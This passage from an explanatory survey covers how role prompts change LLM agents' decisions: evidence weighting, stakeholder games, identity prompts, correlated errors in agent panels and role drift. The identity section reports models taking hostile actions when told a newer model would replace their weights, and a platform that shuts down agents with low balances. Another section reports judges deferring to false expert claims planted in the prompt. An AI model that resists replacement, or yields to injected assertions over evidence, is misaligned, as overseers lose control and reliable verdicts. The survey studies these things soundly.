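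Zhang and colleagues also ran a full factorial experiment that varied three facts: a source's record, the quality of its current evidence, and whether several reports came from separate observations or from a single one. They did not vary the role, but their results matter for experiments that do. The independence of the reports moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1. When the reports were arranged differently, however, independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points. A weight estimated from one arrangement of reports may therefore not apply to another, even for the same model and fact.

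The order of the text can matter almost as much as its content. For Qwen3.5-27B, changing the order in which the reports appeared moved the choice by 44 points, and changing which event happened later moved it by 52. If the fault always comes before the cost estimate in the launch file, part of the weight the model appears to give it may be due to its position. The company should therefore put the fault first in half of the files and the cost estimate first in the other half.

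The weights were also fairly easy to change. Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen models. Restating the relevant facts at the end of the input raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Organising the facts by source added little, but adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect by a further 39 and 47 points, respectively. The rule did not change how the smaller Qwen3.5-9B used the records, but it made that model more sensitive to whether reports were independent. In Qwen3.5-27B, the rule also reduced the influence of when events happened by 12 points. A company that tries to raise one weight should also measure the others.

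All three models stayed at 100% accuracy on scenarios where a trusted record settled the question, even as their weighting changed, so an accuracy test would have missed the changes. The results also suggest a tougher comparison for the safety engineer role, against a neutral agent given an explicit rule for weighing faults. If the rule is more reliable at changing the weight given to information, the role may be unnecessary for that purpose.

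### Claims about the case inside the prompt

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied a different kind of system-prompt text. Their agents judged other agents' completed work and had tools to inspect files, query databases and run tests. In one experiment, the researchers added a line to the system prompt of a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some versions they told the judge that an expert had already found certain kinds of error in the work, and in others they told it to check for those errors.

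The assertion shifted the judge's findings much more than the instruction to check did. It made the judge report more kinds of error in the same work, and confident wording had a larger effect than hedged wording. In a wider comparison of four models, false assertions also led judges to reverse correct verdicts. The two Claude judges often found the right evidence and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the supposed expert.

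Brown and colleagues describe some of these reversals as re-weighting, because the judge cited the same facts as before but drew a harsher conclusion. Their evidence is the judges' written reasoning, which is weaker evidence than a factorial experiment, because a judge that had become more likely to fail any piece of work could write much the same explanation.

The added line was also a claim about the case rather than a role. In the launch model, it would be an extra fact in the file, with its own weight. An agent told "You are a safety engineer who knows that this battery has a hidden fault" may halt more launches simply because it has more evidence than the control agent. A fair test would remove the claim or give it to both agents.

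The findings about the judges don't show that traits phrased as beliefs work better than instructions, because the judges received a specific accusation, whereas "You believe hidden faults are common" expresses a general expectation. The company could compare this belief with the instruction "Check for hidden faults" on files with and without a reported fault. If the belief raises the log-odds of a halt equally on both kinds of file, it has changed the threshold for halting without changing the weight given to reported faults.

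## Testing the role against incentives and the model's own identity

A safety engineer role and a model's training as a helpful assistant probably both favour caution. If an agent in that role recommends a delay for a battery that has overheated, either could be the reason, and the neutral control may well recommend a delay too. The budget officer role is easier to test on this file because it favours launching. If the budget officer recommends a launch and the control recommends a delay, the role has changed the decision despite the assistant's caution.

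A conflict can also separate explanations that otherwise predict the same behaviour. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) makes this argument about agents that cooperate with copies of themselves. An agent may help a copy because it values the copy's success, or only because the two share a goal. To tell which, a researcher has to create a situation in which the agent loses reward when the copy gains it.

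It is hard to give a language model real incentives. People in experiments usually play for money, but a model can't receive any, and Perrault and Wilder point out that it isn't clear it would want to. Most experiments use points instead and rely on the model to value them. If an agent ignores the points, its role may have outweighed them, or the prompt may not have given it a reason to value them.

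### Four stakeholders and a payoff table

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tests roles against payoffs. Four copies of one model acted as an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. The industrialist could pollute or produce cleanly, the government could regulate or not, the activist could campaign or save resources, and the citizen could support green products or buy cheap ones. Each agent chose once, without seeing the others' choices.

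The researchers wrote 53 scenarios, each with payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination in which no agent could raise its payoff by changing only its own choice. In 41 scenarios, the four green choices together formed an equilibrium and the four profit-driven choices did not. In the other 12, the reverse was true. In one of those 12, a debt crisis, the industrialist earned at least 9.5 points by polluting and at most 3 by producing cleanly, whatever the others did.

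The agents had either a role description or only a player number, and either the full payoff table or only a story from which they had to infer the incentives. Each of four open models played every scenario five times under each of the four resulting conditions. The results table shows how often the agents' choices formed an equilibrium.

| Scenarios and model | Roles, payoffs hidden | Roles, payoffs shown | No roles, payoffs hidden | No roles, payoffs shown |
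|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-favouring: Qwen2.5-32B | 89.3% | 74.6% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Green-favouring: Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Green-favouring: Mistral-7B | 100% | 90.2% | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Green-favouring: Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Profit-favouring: Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Profit-favouring: Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| Profit-favouring: Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
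| Profit-favouring: Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the profit-favouring scenarios, agents with roles reached an equilibrium in 4 of 480 runs. The two Qwen models reached one in 65% and 90% of runs when they had no roles and were shown the payoffs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that roles suppress behaviour that follows the payoffs.

The table supports a narrower claim. Llama and Mistral never reached an equilibrium in the profit-favouring scenarios, with or without roles, so the roles can't be what stopped them. Removing the roles made a difference for the Qwen models only when the agents could see the payoffs.

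In the green-favouring scenarios, showing the payoffs to Qwen2.5-32B agents without roles cut the share of runs that reached an equilibrium from 96.1% to 16.6%. Agents that had roles and saw the same payoffs reached one in 74.6% of runs. The agents without roles were not simply following the payoffs, since an agent that worked out the best response should have done well in both kinds of scenario. Once shown the payoffs, they did well only where the equilibrium was profit-driven, so they may have leaned towards choices that looked selfish whether or not those choices gave a higher payoff. They may also have misread the table, which listed up to 64 numbers.

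The measure exaggerates the differences because it combines four choices into one result. If each agent independently made the green choice 64% of the time, all four would do so in only about 17% of runs (0.64⁴ ≈ 0.17). In the profit-favouring scenarios, an activist that always campaigned, as one would expect, could keep the rate at zero even if the industrialist always polluted. A rate of zero therefore doesn't show that every role had overridden its incentives.

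### A stakeholder's viewpoint or an approved answer

The industrialist is the most informative of the four roles because its description mentions a preference for profit. In one sample run with hidden payoffs, Qwen2.5-7B played the industrialist in an economic crisis with 20% unemployment and no enforcement of regulations. The agent wrote that the immediate pressures favoured polluting, but it chose clean production for the sake of sustainability and ethics. This sounds more like an answer people would approve of from an AI assistant than an industrialist's view.

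In another sample run, the same model in the same role could see the payoffs and chose to pollute because polluting earned more. So the role did not always override the incentives. Two runs can't show how common either choice was, but they suggest that the industrialist's behaviour depended partly on whether it had payoff figures to cite.

Without roles and with the payoffs hidden, all four models reached an equilibrium in over 95% of the green-favouring runs, which fits a general leaning towards approved answers. But the stories in those runs also favoured green choices. In one, a carbon tax exceeded all the profits from polluting, so an agent could have chosen clean production just by reading the story carefully.

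The role descriptions also gave agents extra reasons to make the green choice. The industrialist's mentioned that repeated scandals could bring harsh regulation, and the citizen's mentioned that green products lead to cleaner communities in the long term. These claims about consequences could change a decision without giving the agent a different way of judging it, much like the false expert findings in the experiment by Brown and colleagues.

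A bigger problem is that the agents without roles were not a neutral control. Their prompt described them as players in a strategic game and told them to choose "based on the payoff information provided". The printed prompt for agents with roles has no such sentence. According to an appendix, all agents who saw the payoffs were also told to identify a Nash equilibrium, which would make the two conditions more alike, but the printed prompts don't include this instruction. The 90% for Qwen2.5-32B could therefore be due to the instruction to use the payoffs, the missing role, or both.

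Manoranjan and Gaikwad wrote prompts that could help settle this. One kept the roles but told the agents to maximise their payoff and use the persona only for style. Another described the industrialist as a profit-maximising executive who sees regulation as a threat. If that executive still chose clean production at a large loss, the most likely explanation would be the model's own leaning. However, the paper combines the results for its seven wordings, reporting an average of 2.2 to 2.4 kinds of outcome per scenario. This suggests that wording matters, but it doesn't show whether either prompt made the agents follow the payoffs.

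A company testing its budget-officer agent can separate the effect of the role from the effect of an explicit instruction by comparing four prompts: only the role, only an instruction to minimise cost, both, and neither. If adding the role to the instruction changes nothing, the company can drop the role.

### Selfish characters who share

A similar leaning towards cooperation may explain the results of a repeated game with much more colourful roles. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 Portuguese characters and assigned them to four small open models through the system prompt. The characters included a trusting psychology student and a friendly car salesman who always thinks of his own profit. In each round, the agent and an opponent run by GPT-4.1 mini exchanged remarks, then each chose to split or steal. The payoffs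 were the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Besta and colleagues used, with splitting as the cooperative choice.

Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. The self-interested characters stole more often than the trusting ones but still mostly split. Two of the models, Phi-4 and Ministral 3, split in every round of most games.

Every agent in the experiment had a character, so the results can't show how much of this cooperation would have happened anyway. Leon and colleagues acknowledge that the models' default behaviour limits how far they can isolate the effect of the characters. Each combination of character, model and temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's output is) had only one game. Ministral agents often announced their choice at the end of their remarks, which gave the opponent a reason to adjust.

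Splitting can be in character for a selfish player. If the salesman steals in every round, and his opponent splits once and then steals for the rest of the game, the salesman earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 14, for a total of 19. Two players who always split earn 45 each. An opponent that always split would be a better test, because the salesman could then earn 75 by stealing every time, and splitting would be much harder to reconcile with his role. Leon and colleagues recommend fixed opponents of this kind for future experiments.

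### Telling the model what it is

Roles such as car salesman and safety engineer give the model an occupation but don't specify what kind of entity it is. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the model in the debugger role still called itself Qwen. A system prompt can also specify the model's identity, by telling it that it is this one conversation (an *instance*), the trained weights that produce every conversation, or a character that could continue in a later model. *The Artificial Self* (2026), a paper on how AI systems model their own identity, reports that switching between such identities can change a model's actions as much as giving it different goals.

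Many goals refer to the agent itself, so what an agent identifies with may affect its choices. In some safety tests, models took hostile actions after learning that a newer model would replace their weights. An agent that identifies with its weights has something to lose, but one that identifies with the whole family of models might see replacement as a stage in growing older. Similar choices come up in the simulated platform that Perrault and Wilder built. In one example, an agent has 9 credits and owes 10 for its upkeep, and the platform shuts down any agent whose balance falls below zero. The agent must choose among work packages, some of which also pay another agent or pay toward its own continuation. An agent that identifies with this instance seems to have more reason to protect its balance than one that identifies with weights that also run elsewhere.

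The comparison with goals depends on which goals and situations the researchers chose. Self-identity should matter most when a decision affects the agent's own future. A battery launch does not, so there is little reason to expect telling the reviewer it is "the weights" to change its recommendation.

*The Artificial Self* also tested which identities models accept. Fifteen models received one of seven identities as a system prompt and then rated a switch to each of the seven from −2 to +2. The average rating was 0.59 for the weights identity, 0.58 for the character identity, −0.02 for a purely professional identity, −0.96 for a list of rules, and −1.72 for a version of the weights identity with built-in contradictions. Rewording the weights identity barely changed its rating, so the models were probably responding to its meaning.

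In a second experiment, 13 models preferred the coherent identity they already had over the alternatives in 75% to 96% of trials, depending on the identity. But when the system prompt contained only the model's name and the words "an AI assistant", they preferred a different identity 84% of the time. A sparse role may therefore be less stable than a detailed one. However, the experiment measured ratings, and the results of Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a model may not act on its questionnaire answers.

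A follow-up experiment gave five models identities that contradicted themselves, such as one that expressed solidarity with other instances and also called them strangers. On average, the models rated the coherent versions higher. But when the system prompt contained a contradictory identity, that identity received the highest average rating in 36 of 48 comparisons. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 always favoured the identity they had. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions but sometimes explained them away as useful tensions.

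A role can contradict itself even if the agent accepts it without complaint. Suppose a developer tells an agent acting as a safety engineer to put safety before the schedule, and a colleague later adds that it must never hold up a launch without proof of a defect. The agent may resolve the conflict without mentioning it. The developer could test which instruction it follows by giving it a file with a suspected but unproven fault.

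### Reusing a role with a different model

The four models in the stakeholder game responded differently to the same prompts. When the agents had no roles, showing them the payoffs in the green-favouring scenarios lowered Llama's rate only from 97.6% to 93.2%, but Mistral's from 98.0% to 50.2%. Yet Mistral never reached the profit-driven equilibrium in the other scenarios. All four were small, older models, so this particular pattern may not matter much today. But newer commercial models also respond differently to the same prompts, and a role can have the opposite of its intended effect.

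In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), Han, Huynh and colleagues told five commercial models either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Two copies of the same model then played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with penalties instead of rewards. Each received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received no penalty and the other received 10. The researchers repeated the game in five languages and multiplied all the penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory, this scaling should not affect the models' choices, because the relative sizes of the penalties stay the same.

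Scaling the penalties changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more often with the selfish role than with the cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead cooperated more often with the cooperative role.

An error in the prompts may partly explain why the selfish role increased cooperation. The Arabic and Chinese versions listed the numbers as penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward. A selfish agent that treated the penalties as rewards would have a good reason to cooperate, because it would get more by doing so whatever its opponent did (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0). Han and colleagues kept these versions to match an earlier experiment and treated each language as a separate stimulus. The error doesn't explain why the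 scale mattered or why the models differed, since every model received the same prompts.

The effect of the scale also matters for the launch review. A file can give the cost of a delay as "0.3 million dollars" or "300,000 dollars", and a role might work differently depending on which the file uses. The company should test the role with the units and language that its real files use.

When the company changes the model, it has to rerun the neutral control as well as the role. The following invented numbers show what can go wrong with a single file.

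| | Neutral control delays | Safety engineer delays | Effect of the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 73% | +23 points |
| New model | 88% | 73% | −15 points |

The new model is more cautious by default, and the engineer role now makes it less cautious. The role's effect on the log-odds of recommending a delay has gone from +1 to −1. A company that tested only the engineer would wrongly conclude that the prompt still works, because the engineer recommends a delay equally often with both models.

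The company could also make the opposite mistake and underestimate the role's influence. If the role still added 1 to the log-odds, its effect would shrink from 23 percentage points to 7, only because the new control already recommends a delay so often. The company could check this on a file where the new control recommends a delay about half the time.

Perrault and Wilder report that current frontier models' cooperative tendencies are not very stable, and that reframing the task or suggesting a different role can greatly change their behaviour. They therefore expect results from one setting to be of limited use in predicting behaviour in another. A new version of the same model is also a reason to repeat the test. The company should start with the files on which the role and the old model's default behaviour favoured different decisions, because a weakened or reversed effect of the role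 is most likely to show up there.

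## Combining several differently primed agents

A company may ask agents primed as a safety engineer, a budget officer and a customer advocate to review the same launch file because it wants to cover more considerations. Only one of them then has to notice that a customer's letter mentions a swollen casing. Or the company may want to make fewer mistakes by taking a majority vote. A vote corrects one agent's mistake only if most of the others get that file right, so voting helps less when the agents tend to be wrong on the same files. A group can therefore be good for one purpose and poor for the other. The specialists in the tumour-board experiment by Stifini and colleagues mostly missed the same cases, which made them a poor group for voting regardless of the range of considerations their reports covered.

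### How much roles widen the range of opinions

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, put 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations to seven chat models. The questions covered subjects such as AI ethics, religion and gender politics. The system prompts described the same 20 people at four levels of detail. The shortest was a single sentence, such as "You are an elementary school teacher". The next added a name and details such as age, race and location. The third also gave education, income, religion and political leaning, in about 60 words, and the longest added a life story of about 150 words. The control prompt was "You are a helpful assistant".

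The models answered in three ways. In the first, each persona gave one answer on its own. In the second, each persona also answered two rounds of neutral follow-up questions, such as "What other thoughts do you have on this topic?" In the third, five personas held a three-round discussion and could read everything said in earlier rounds.

A language model then split the answers into separate opinions, leaving out facts, practical advice and anything a persona said about itself. This removed some of the role text that would have made the answers look more varied than they were. Yao measured how far apart in meaning the opinions were on average and counted how many categories they fell into.

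The one-sentence occupation made opinions more varied on all seven models, and on most of them it produced more than half of the total gain. Its effect was about 2.5 times that of the best low-effort alternative, giving each copy one of five personality descriptions, such as "analytical and cautious". Raising the temperature, asking for diverse perspectives and merely mentioning demographic categories had almost no effect. Some of the occupations' advantage may come from the larger number of different prompts, since there were 20 occupations and only five personality descriptions.

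Adding more detail did not reliably help. On three models, opinions varied less with the basic demographic details than with the occupation alone. People who compared 42 pairs of answers leaned the same way, but the difference was not significant. The third level of detail added almost nothing, and the life story helped slightly on every model. Yao suggests that an occupation has broad associations, while further details push the model towards a stereotype.

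When agents answered alone, those with the longest descriptions produced 46% more categories of opinion than the control for the same number of opinions. But they gave about 40% fewer opinions per question (204 instead of 338), so a company that pays for a fixed number of reviews would see a smaller increase in different points overall.

Adding more personas widened coverage more than lengthening each persona's description. When Yao divided the 20 personas into four groups of five, between 59% and 82% of the categories in one group had no close match in another. Some of this is chance, since two random halves of the control answers already differed in about 30% of their categories, and smaller groups would probably differ more. Still, a company that already has a good one-sentence description of a safety engineer would probably gain more from adding a logistics manager than from expanding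 that description.

These results concern variety of opinion on questions about values. They don't show that the opinions were sensible or matched what real teachers think. A launch file also gives agents much less freedom than a question about religion does.

### Choosing roles that differ from each other

The 20 people in that experiment were varied, but nobody had selected them to produce the widest possible range of answers. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for sets of five personas that would produce that range. They turned each persona description into a point in a numerical space, where similar descriptions lie close together, and chose the five whose closest pair was farthest apart. In a second method, a model first wrote new personas for the sparse parts of the space.

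In one test, Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, generated unusual uses for everyday objects such as a tin can. Compared with no persona, five random personas increased the spread of the answers by 8.7%, and five of the new, far-apart personas increased it by 78.8%. The number of distinct categories per valid answer rose by about 15% with the random personas and 50% with the far-apart ones, so the advantage of the far-apart personas depends partly on the measure of variety. The average usefulness rating fell by about 5%.

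Random personas did better on open-ended chat questions, which are closer to the ones Yao used. On those questions, they achieved more than half the reduction in similarity that the specially written personas did. Careful selection of personas may therefore matter more for inventing ideas than for collecting opinions.

On the tin-can task, a prompt designed to encourage creativity produced more varied answers than either kind of persona. The results imply that its spread was about twice that of the far-apart personas, though its answers were less useful. Adding the personas to this prompt increased the spread by another 19%. The prompt was written for the task, which may explain why it worked when a generic request for diverse perspectives did almost nothing. A company should compare its roles with an instruction written carefully for its own task, such as a checklist of the kinds of risk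 a review has to cover.

The distance between two descriptions also only roughly predicts what the agents will notice in a particular file. Across 14 sets of personas, its correlation with the spread of answers on the tin-can task was 0.40, with a margin of error that included zero. The descriptions of a poet and a shepherd may be far apart, but neither agent may have much to say about carrying costs. The safety engineer, the budget officer and the customer advocate make a better set than three kinds of engineer because each has a reason to look at a different part of the file.

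### What discussion does to the range of ideas

The company could let the three reviewers talk to each other, but roles seem to add less variety in a discussion. In Yao's experiment, the longest descriptions produced 82% more categories of opinion when each persona answered follow-up questions, but only 15% more when five personas held a discussion. The discussions involved fewer personas, which may explain part of the gap. The rest is probably because agents read each other's answers and converge.

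Discussion can still raise points that nobody would have made alone. After correcting for chance, Yao found that about half the categories of opinion in the discussions were missing from the follow-up conversations, and vice versa. To cover more points, it makes sense to collect separate reviews, hold a discussion as well, and keep the points from both.

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that a group's organisation can matter more than the variety of its members' roles. They tested five kinds of agent group, made up mainly of copies of DeepSeek-V3. Each kind held 50 sessions on each of 20 research topics and wrote a proposal at the end of every session. The researchers measured the variety of the proposals with a *Vendi score*, which estimates how many effectively different ideas a set of texts contains. Groups of early-career researchers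 without a leader scored 8.08. Groups of experts from different fields, which many developers would build, scored lowest, at 4.65.

Chen and colleagues attribute this loss of variety to the combination of expertise and hierarchy, because senior personas produced more variety than junior ones when every agent took part as an equal. The experts' proposals also received slightly higher quality ratings, 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88, although DeepSeek-V3 itself was the judge.

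The score compares final proposals from separate sessions. A low score means the experts reached similar proposals each time, but they may have considered many possibilities in each session. A company that runs one panel and reads the whole transcript may lose less of the range of ideas than the scores suggest. If it reads only the final recommendation, it could lose most of the range it wanted.

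Increasing the number of agents from three to seven raised the Vendi score only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Having the agents write down their ideas before reading anyone else's helped more, giving the discussions more variety at the start. Splitting the agents into subgroups kept them criticising each other's ideas for longer. In *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming*, Straub, Khan and colleagues (2025) built a system in which agents primed as a doctor and a virtual-reality engineer each propose five ideas alone and then ten more together. They tested it on only one question, so it is more useful as an example of the procedure than as evidence that it works.

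### Effective group size

If the agents vote, the company needs to know how strongly their errors are correlated. It can record a 1 for every file an agent gets wrong and a 0 for every file it gets right, then calculate the correlation *r* between two agents' records. Suppose each agent is wrong on 20% of files. If their errors are independent, the second agent is also wrong on 20% of the files the first gets wrong. That share rises to 36% when *r* is 0.2 and to 68% when *r* is 0.6.

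Now take the share of *n* agents that get a file wrong. If each agent has an error rate of *q* and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the variance of that share is

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. With independent errors, the last factor is 1. With correlated errors, the variance is as large as it would be for a smaller number of independent agents. That number is the *effective group size*:

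$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Five agents count as about 1.5 independent ones when *r* is 0.6, and as about 2.8 when *r* is 0.2. Adding more agents soon helps very little, because the effective size can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.7 when *r* is 0.6.

The effective size describes how much independent information the votes contain, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) warns that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose one agent recommends a delay for every battery and another recommends a launch for every battery. Exactly one of them is wrong each time, so *r* is −1 and the formula gives an infinite group size, even though their votes contain no information. Roles that push the threshold in opposite directions can therefore lower the correlation without making the group better at telling batteries apart.

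### Different roles or different models

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, measured how strongly errors correlated between roles. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, prompted as a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, judged whether a set of evidence supported a claim. The correlation was 0.516 between the sceptic and the advocate, 0.645 between the sceptic and the expert, and 0.858 between the advocate and the expert, an average of 0.67. Some of this correlation may come from discussion, because the agents read each other's arguments before giving their final verdicts. The lowest correlation was between the two roles whose instructions favoured opposite verdicts, so it may reflect different thresholds for judging a claim supported more than differences in how they weighed the evidence.

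Rewording the role prompts did not solve the problem. Ji had a model study the panel's failures and rewrite the prompts, but 49 of 120 test items remained wrong under every version. Errors were similarly correlated in the tumour-board experiment, where the specialists did not talk to each other. The numbers of cases missed by one, two or all three specialists imply an average correlation of roughly 0.58.

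The evidence is mixed on whether models from different developers are much more independent. Hossain and colleagues asked models to judge which of two answers was better. On one dataset, the average correlation was 0.20 among five small open-weight models and 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 among GPT-4o, Llama and DeepSeek when they determined the outcomes of events that people had bet on. The table shows what these correlations mean for a group of three.

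| Agents | Task | Average correlation | Three agents count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three roles on GPT-5.5 Chat | Checking claims against evidence | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Three specialist roles on GPT-5 | Recommending cancer treatment | about 0.58 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Llama and DeepSeek | Determining the outcomes of events | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Judging answers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
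| Three Gemini models | Judging answers | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Small open-weight models | Judging answers | 0.20 | 2.1 |

Three strong models from different companies were about as correlated as three roles on one model. This doesn't prove that changing the model is no better than changing the role, because the tasks differed, and a task with many cases that are hard for every agent will produce high correlations. Settling the question would require measuring both on the same files. The nearest comparison comes from Hossain and colleagues, who gave each small model two prompt formats. Judges from the same model family shared slightly fewer errors than judges from different families on one dataset, and clearly more on another. However, a prompt format isn't a role, and these models were right only about 63% of the time.

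*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

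Correlated errors remove most of the benefit of voting among strong models. The three frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested had an average accuracy of 92%. With independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it reached only 93.3%. Adding models with more independent errors helps only if those models are accurate enough. The average error correlation between a frontier model and a small model was only 0.07, yet a group of six frontier and five small models scored 91.5%, lower than the three frontier models. On a harder dataset, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

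Instructing copies of one model to reason differently has also helped less than hoped. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a mathematics competition entry that gave copies different strategies, such as "small cases first" and "work backwards", in the hope that their errors would differ. Changing the prompts moved the score by at most about 2 points, while using a larger model from the same family raised it by about 8.

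### Groups whose members must act differently

Agents succeed at some tasks only if they don't all do the same thing. Riedl (2025) tested this with a guessing game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each of ten agents chose a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents could not see each other's guesses and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If it was too high and all ten lowered their guesses, the next sum was likely to be too low, so the agents needed to react differently from one another.

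Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents without personas, 200 with a detailed persona for each agent, and 200 with personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The personas made the agents differ in stable ways, but the success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Some other models succeeded more often with personas.

The statistical analysis suggests a possible reason for the weak result. Groups did better when their members both contributed something different and worked towards the same goal, and neither was enough alone. For example, a budget officer who always guesses low differs from the others, but that helps only if someone else compensates. Only the groups with the added instruction showed clear signs of both different contributions and a shared goal.

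The results of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* are more favourable to roles. In this study, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models tasks such as naming any city in the world, and promised a reward if another player gave a different answer. Two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 9% for two different models and 4% for two people. Copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time. Personas based on the human participants made matching answers less common, as did mixing models.

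Ballestero and colleagues also found a simpler way to make copies differ. When they told the models to write a long list of valid answers and pick one at random, the copies' answers matched less often. Random choice works for naming cities, where any city will do, but it would be a bad way to make three reviewers of a battery disagree, because the company wants differences that come from the file.

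### Choosing the source of the difference

Whatever the company wants from its reviewers, each one should finish a review and record a verdict before any discussion. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate. When each agent revised its answer alone for the same number of rounds, they counted as 1.70 to 2.10. If the reviewers all agree after a long debate, the company has little more evidence than it would from a single review.

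Discussion can still improve accuracy. Ji found that on one dataset, agents that could read the earlier rounds were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% when they could not. But the panel leaned towards rejecting claims when the sceptic spoke first and towards accepting them when the advocate did. If the safety engineer always opens the discussion, part of the panel's caution may come from the speaking order. The company can vary the order and compare the final verdicts with those recorded before the discussion.

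To test whether the roles contribute anything, the company should compare three roles with three runs of the neutral control, because extra runs alone can also raise new points and cancel out random mistakes. To measure coverage, it can remove the role names, merge duplicate points and count the relevant ones that remain. To measure errors, it needs past launches where it knows the right decision. Twenty launches won't be enough if the agents get most of them right. Even with 400 examples, the correlation between the three frontier models could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68.

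If the company mainly wants coverage, it can reasonably start with one good model and a few one-sentence roles. If it wants a vote to catch errors, it should test a second model on its own files and keep that model only if the group makes fewer mistakes than the better model alone.

Giving agents different roles or running them on different models can't correct a file that is wrong or incomplete. Ji points out that agents sharing the same evidence can notice details that others overlooked, but discussion can't give them a missing source. The study of betting markets likewise attributes many of the shared errors to retrieved evidence that was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. If the test laboratory left a failed batch out of the launch file, the safety engineer, the budget officer and a copy of another company's model will all miss it. A single agent with access to the laboratory's raw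 records might notice the omission, even if its system prompt gives it no role.

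## Keeping the role in place over a long task

The launch reviews so far have been short enough for a single answer. In a longer task, the safety engineer might work through a thousand test reports over two days, run calculations and exchange messages with the budget officer. Its role may drift over that time, so that it starts out recommending delays more readily than the neutral control but ends up recommending whatever the control would.

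### Measuring drift

The basic method is to ask the same question at intervals and compare the answers. *SPASM* (2026), a system for generating long dialogues, asks an agent about its persona before the conversation and again at turn *t*. It converts both answers into numerical vectors and calculates

$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1-\cos\left(E(A^{(0)}),\,E(A^{(t)})\right)$$

where *A*⁽⁰⁾ is the first answer, *A*⁽ᵗ⁾ the later one and *E* the conversion. The score is 0 when the vectors point the same way, and it rises as the answers diverge in meaning. It can't show whether the agent has moved towards the control or whether its decisions have changed.

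A better probe for the launch review is to have the model make a decision, such as whether to delay a battery's launch after two units overheated. The control, a model with no role, has to answer the same question at the same stage of the same task, because a long task can change its behavior too. The numbers below are invented.

| | Safety engineer delays | Neutral control delays | Role's effect on the log-odds |
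|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 73% | 50% | +1 |
| Later, if the engineer becomes like the control | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Later, if the task makes both more cautious | 88% | 73% | +1 |
| Later, if only the control becomes more cautious | 73% | 73% | 0 |

If the developer compared the engineer's later answers only with its first ones, they would mistake a shift toward caution in both agents for a loss of the role, and would miss a real loss when only the control changed. The developer also has to compare the answers with what the role was meant to do, since an agent's answers can stay consistent even if it never acted like a safety engineer.

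Asking the probe question in the working conversation would leave both the question and the answer in the context the agent reads afterwards. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking the question in a copy of the conversation, which is then discarded.

Asking an agent whether it is still a safety engineer is not enough to establish that it still behaves like one. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves barely changed during a conversation, while observer ratings of the persona in their behaviour declined. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) found the same pattern but cautions that a lower rating doesn't prove the model has forgotten its persona. The conversation may have given the model less reason to show it.

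### Attention to the system prompt

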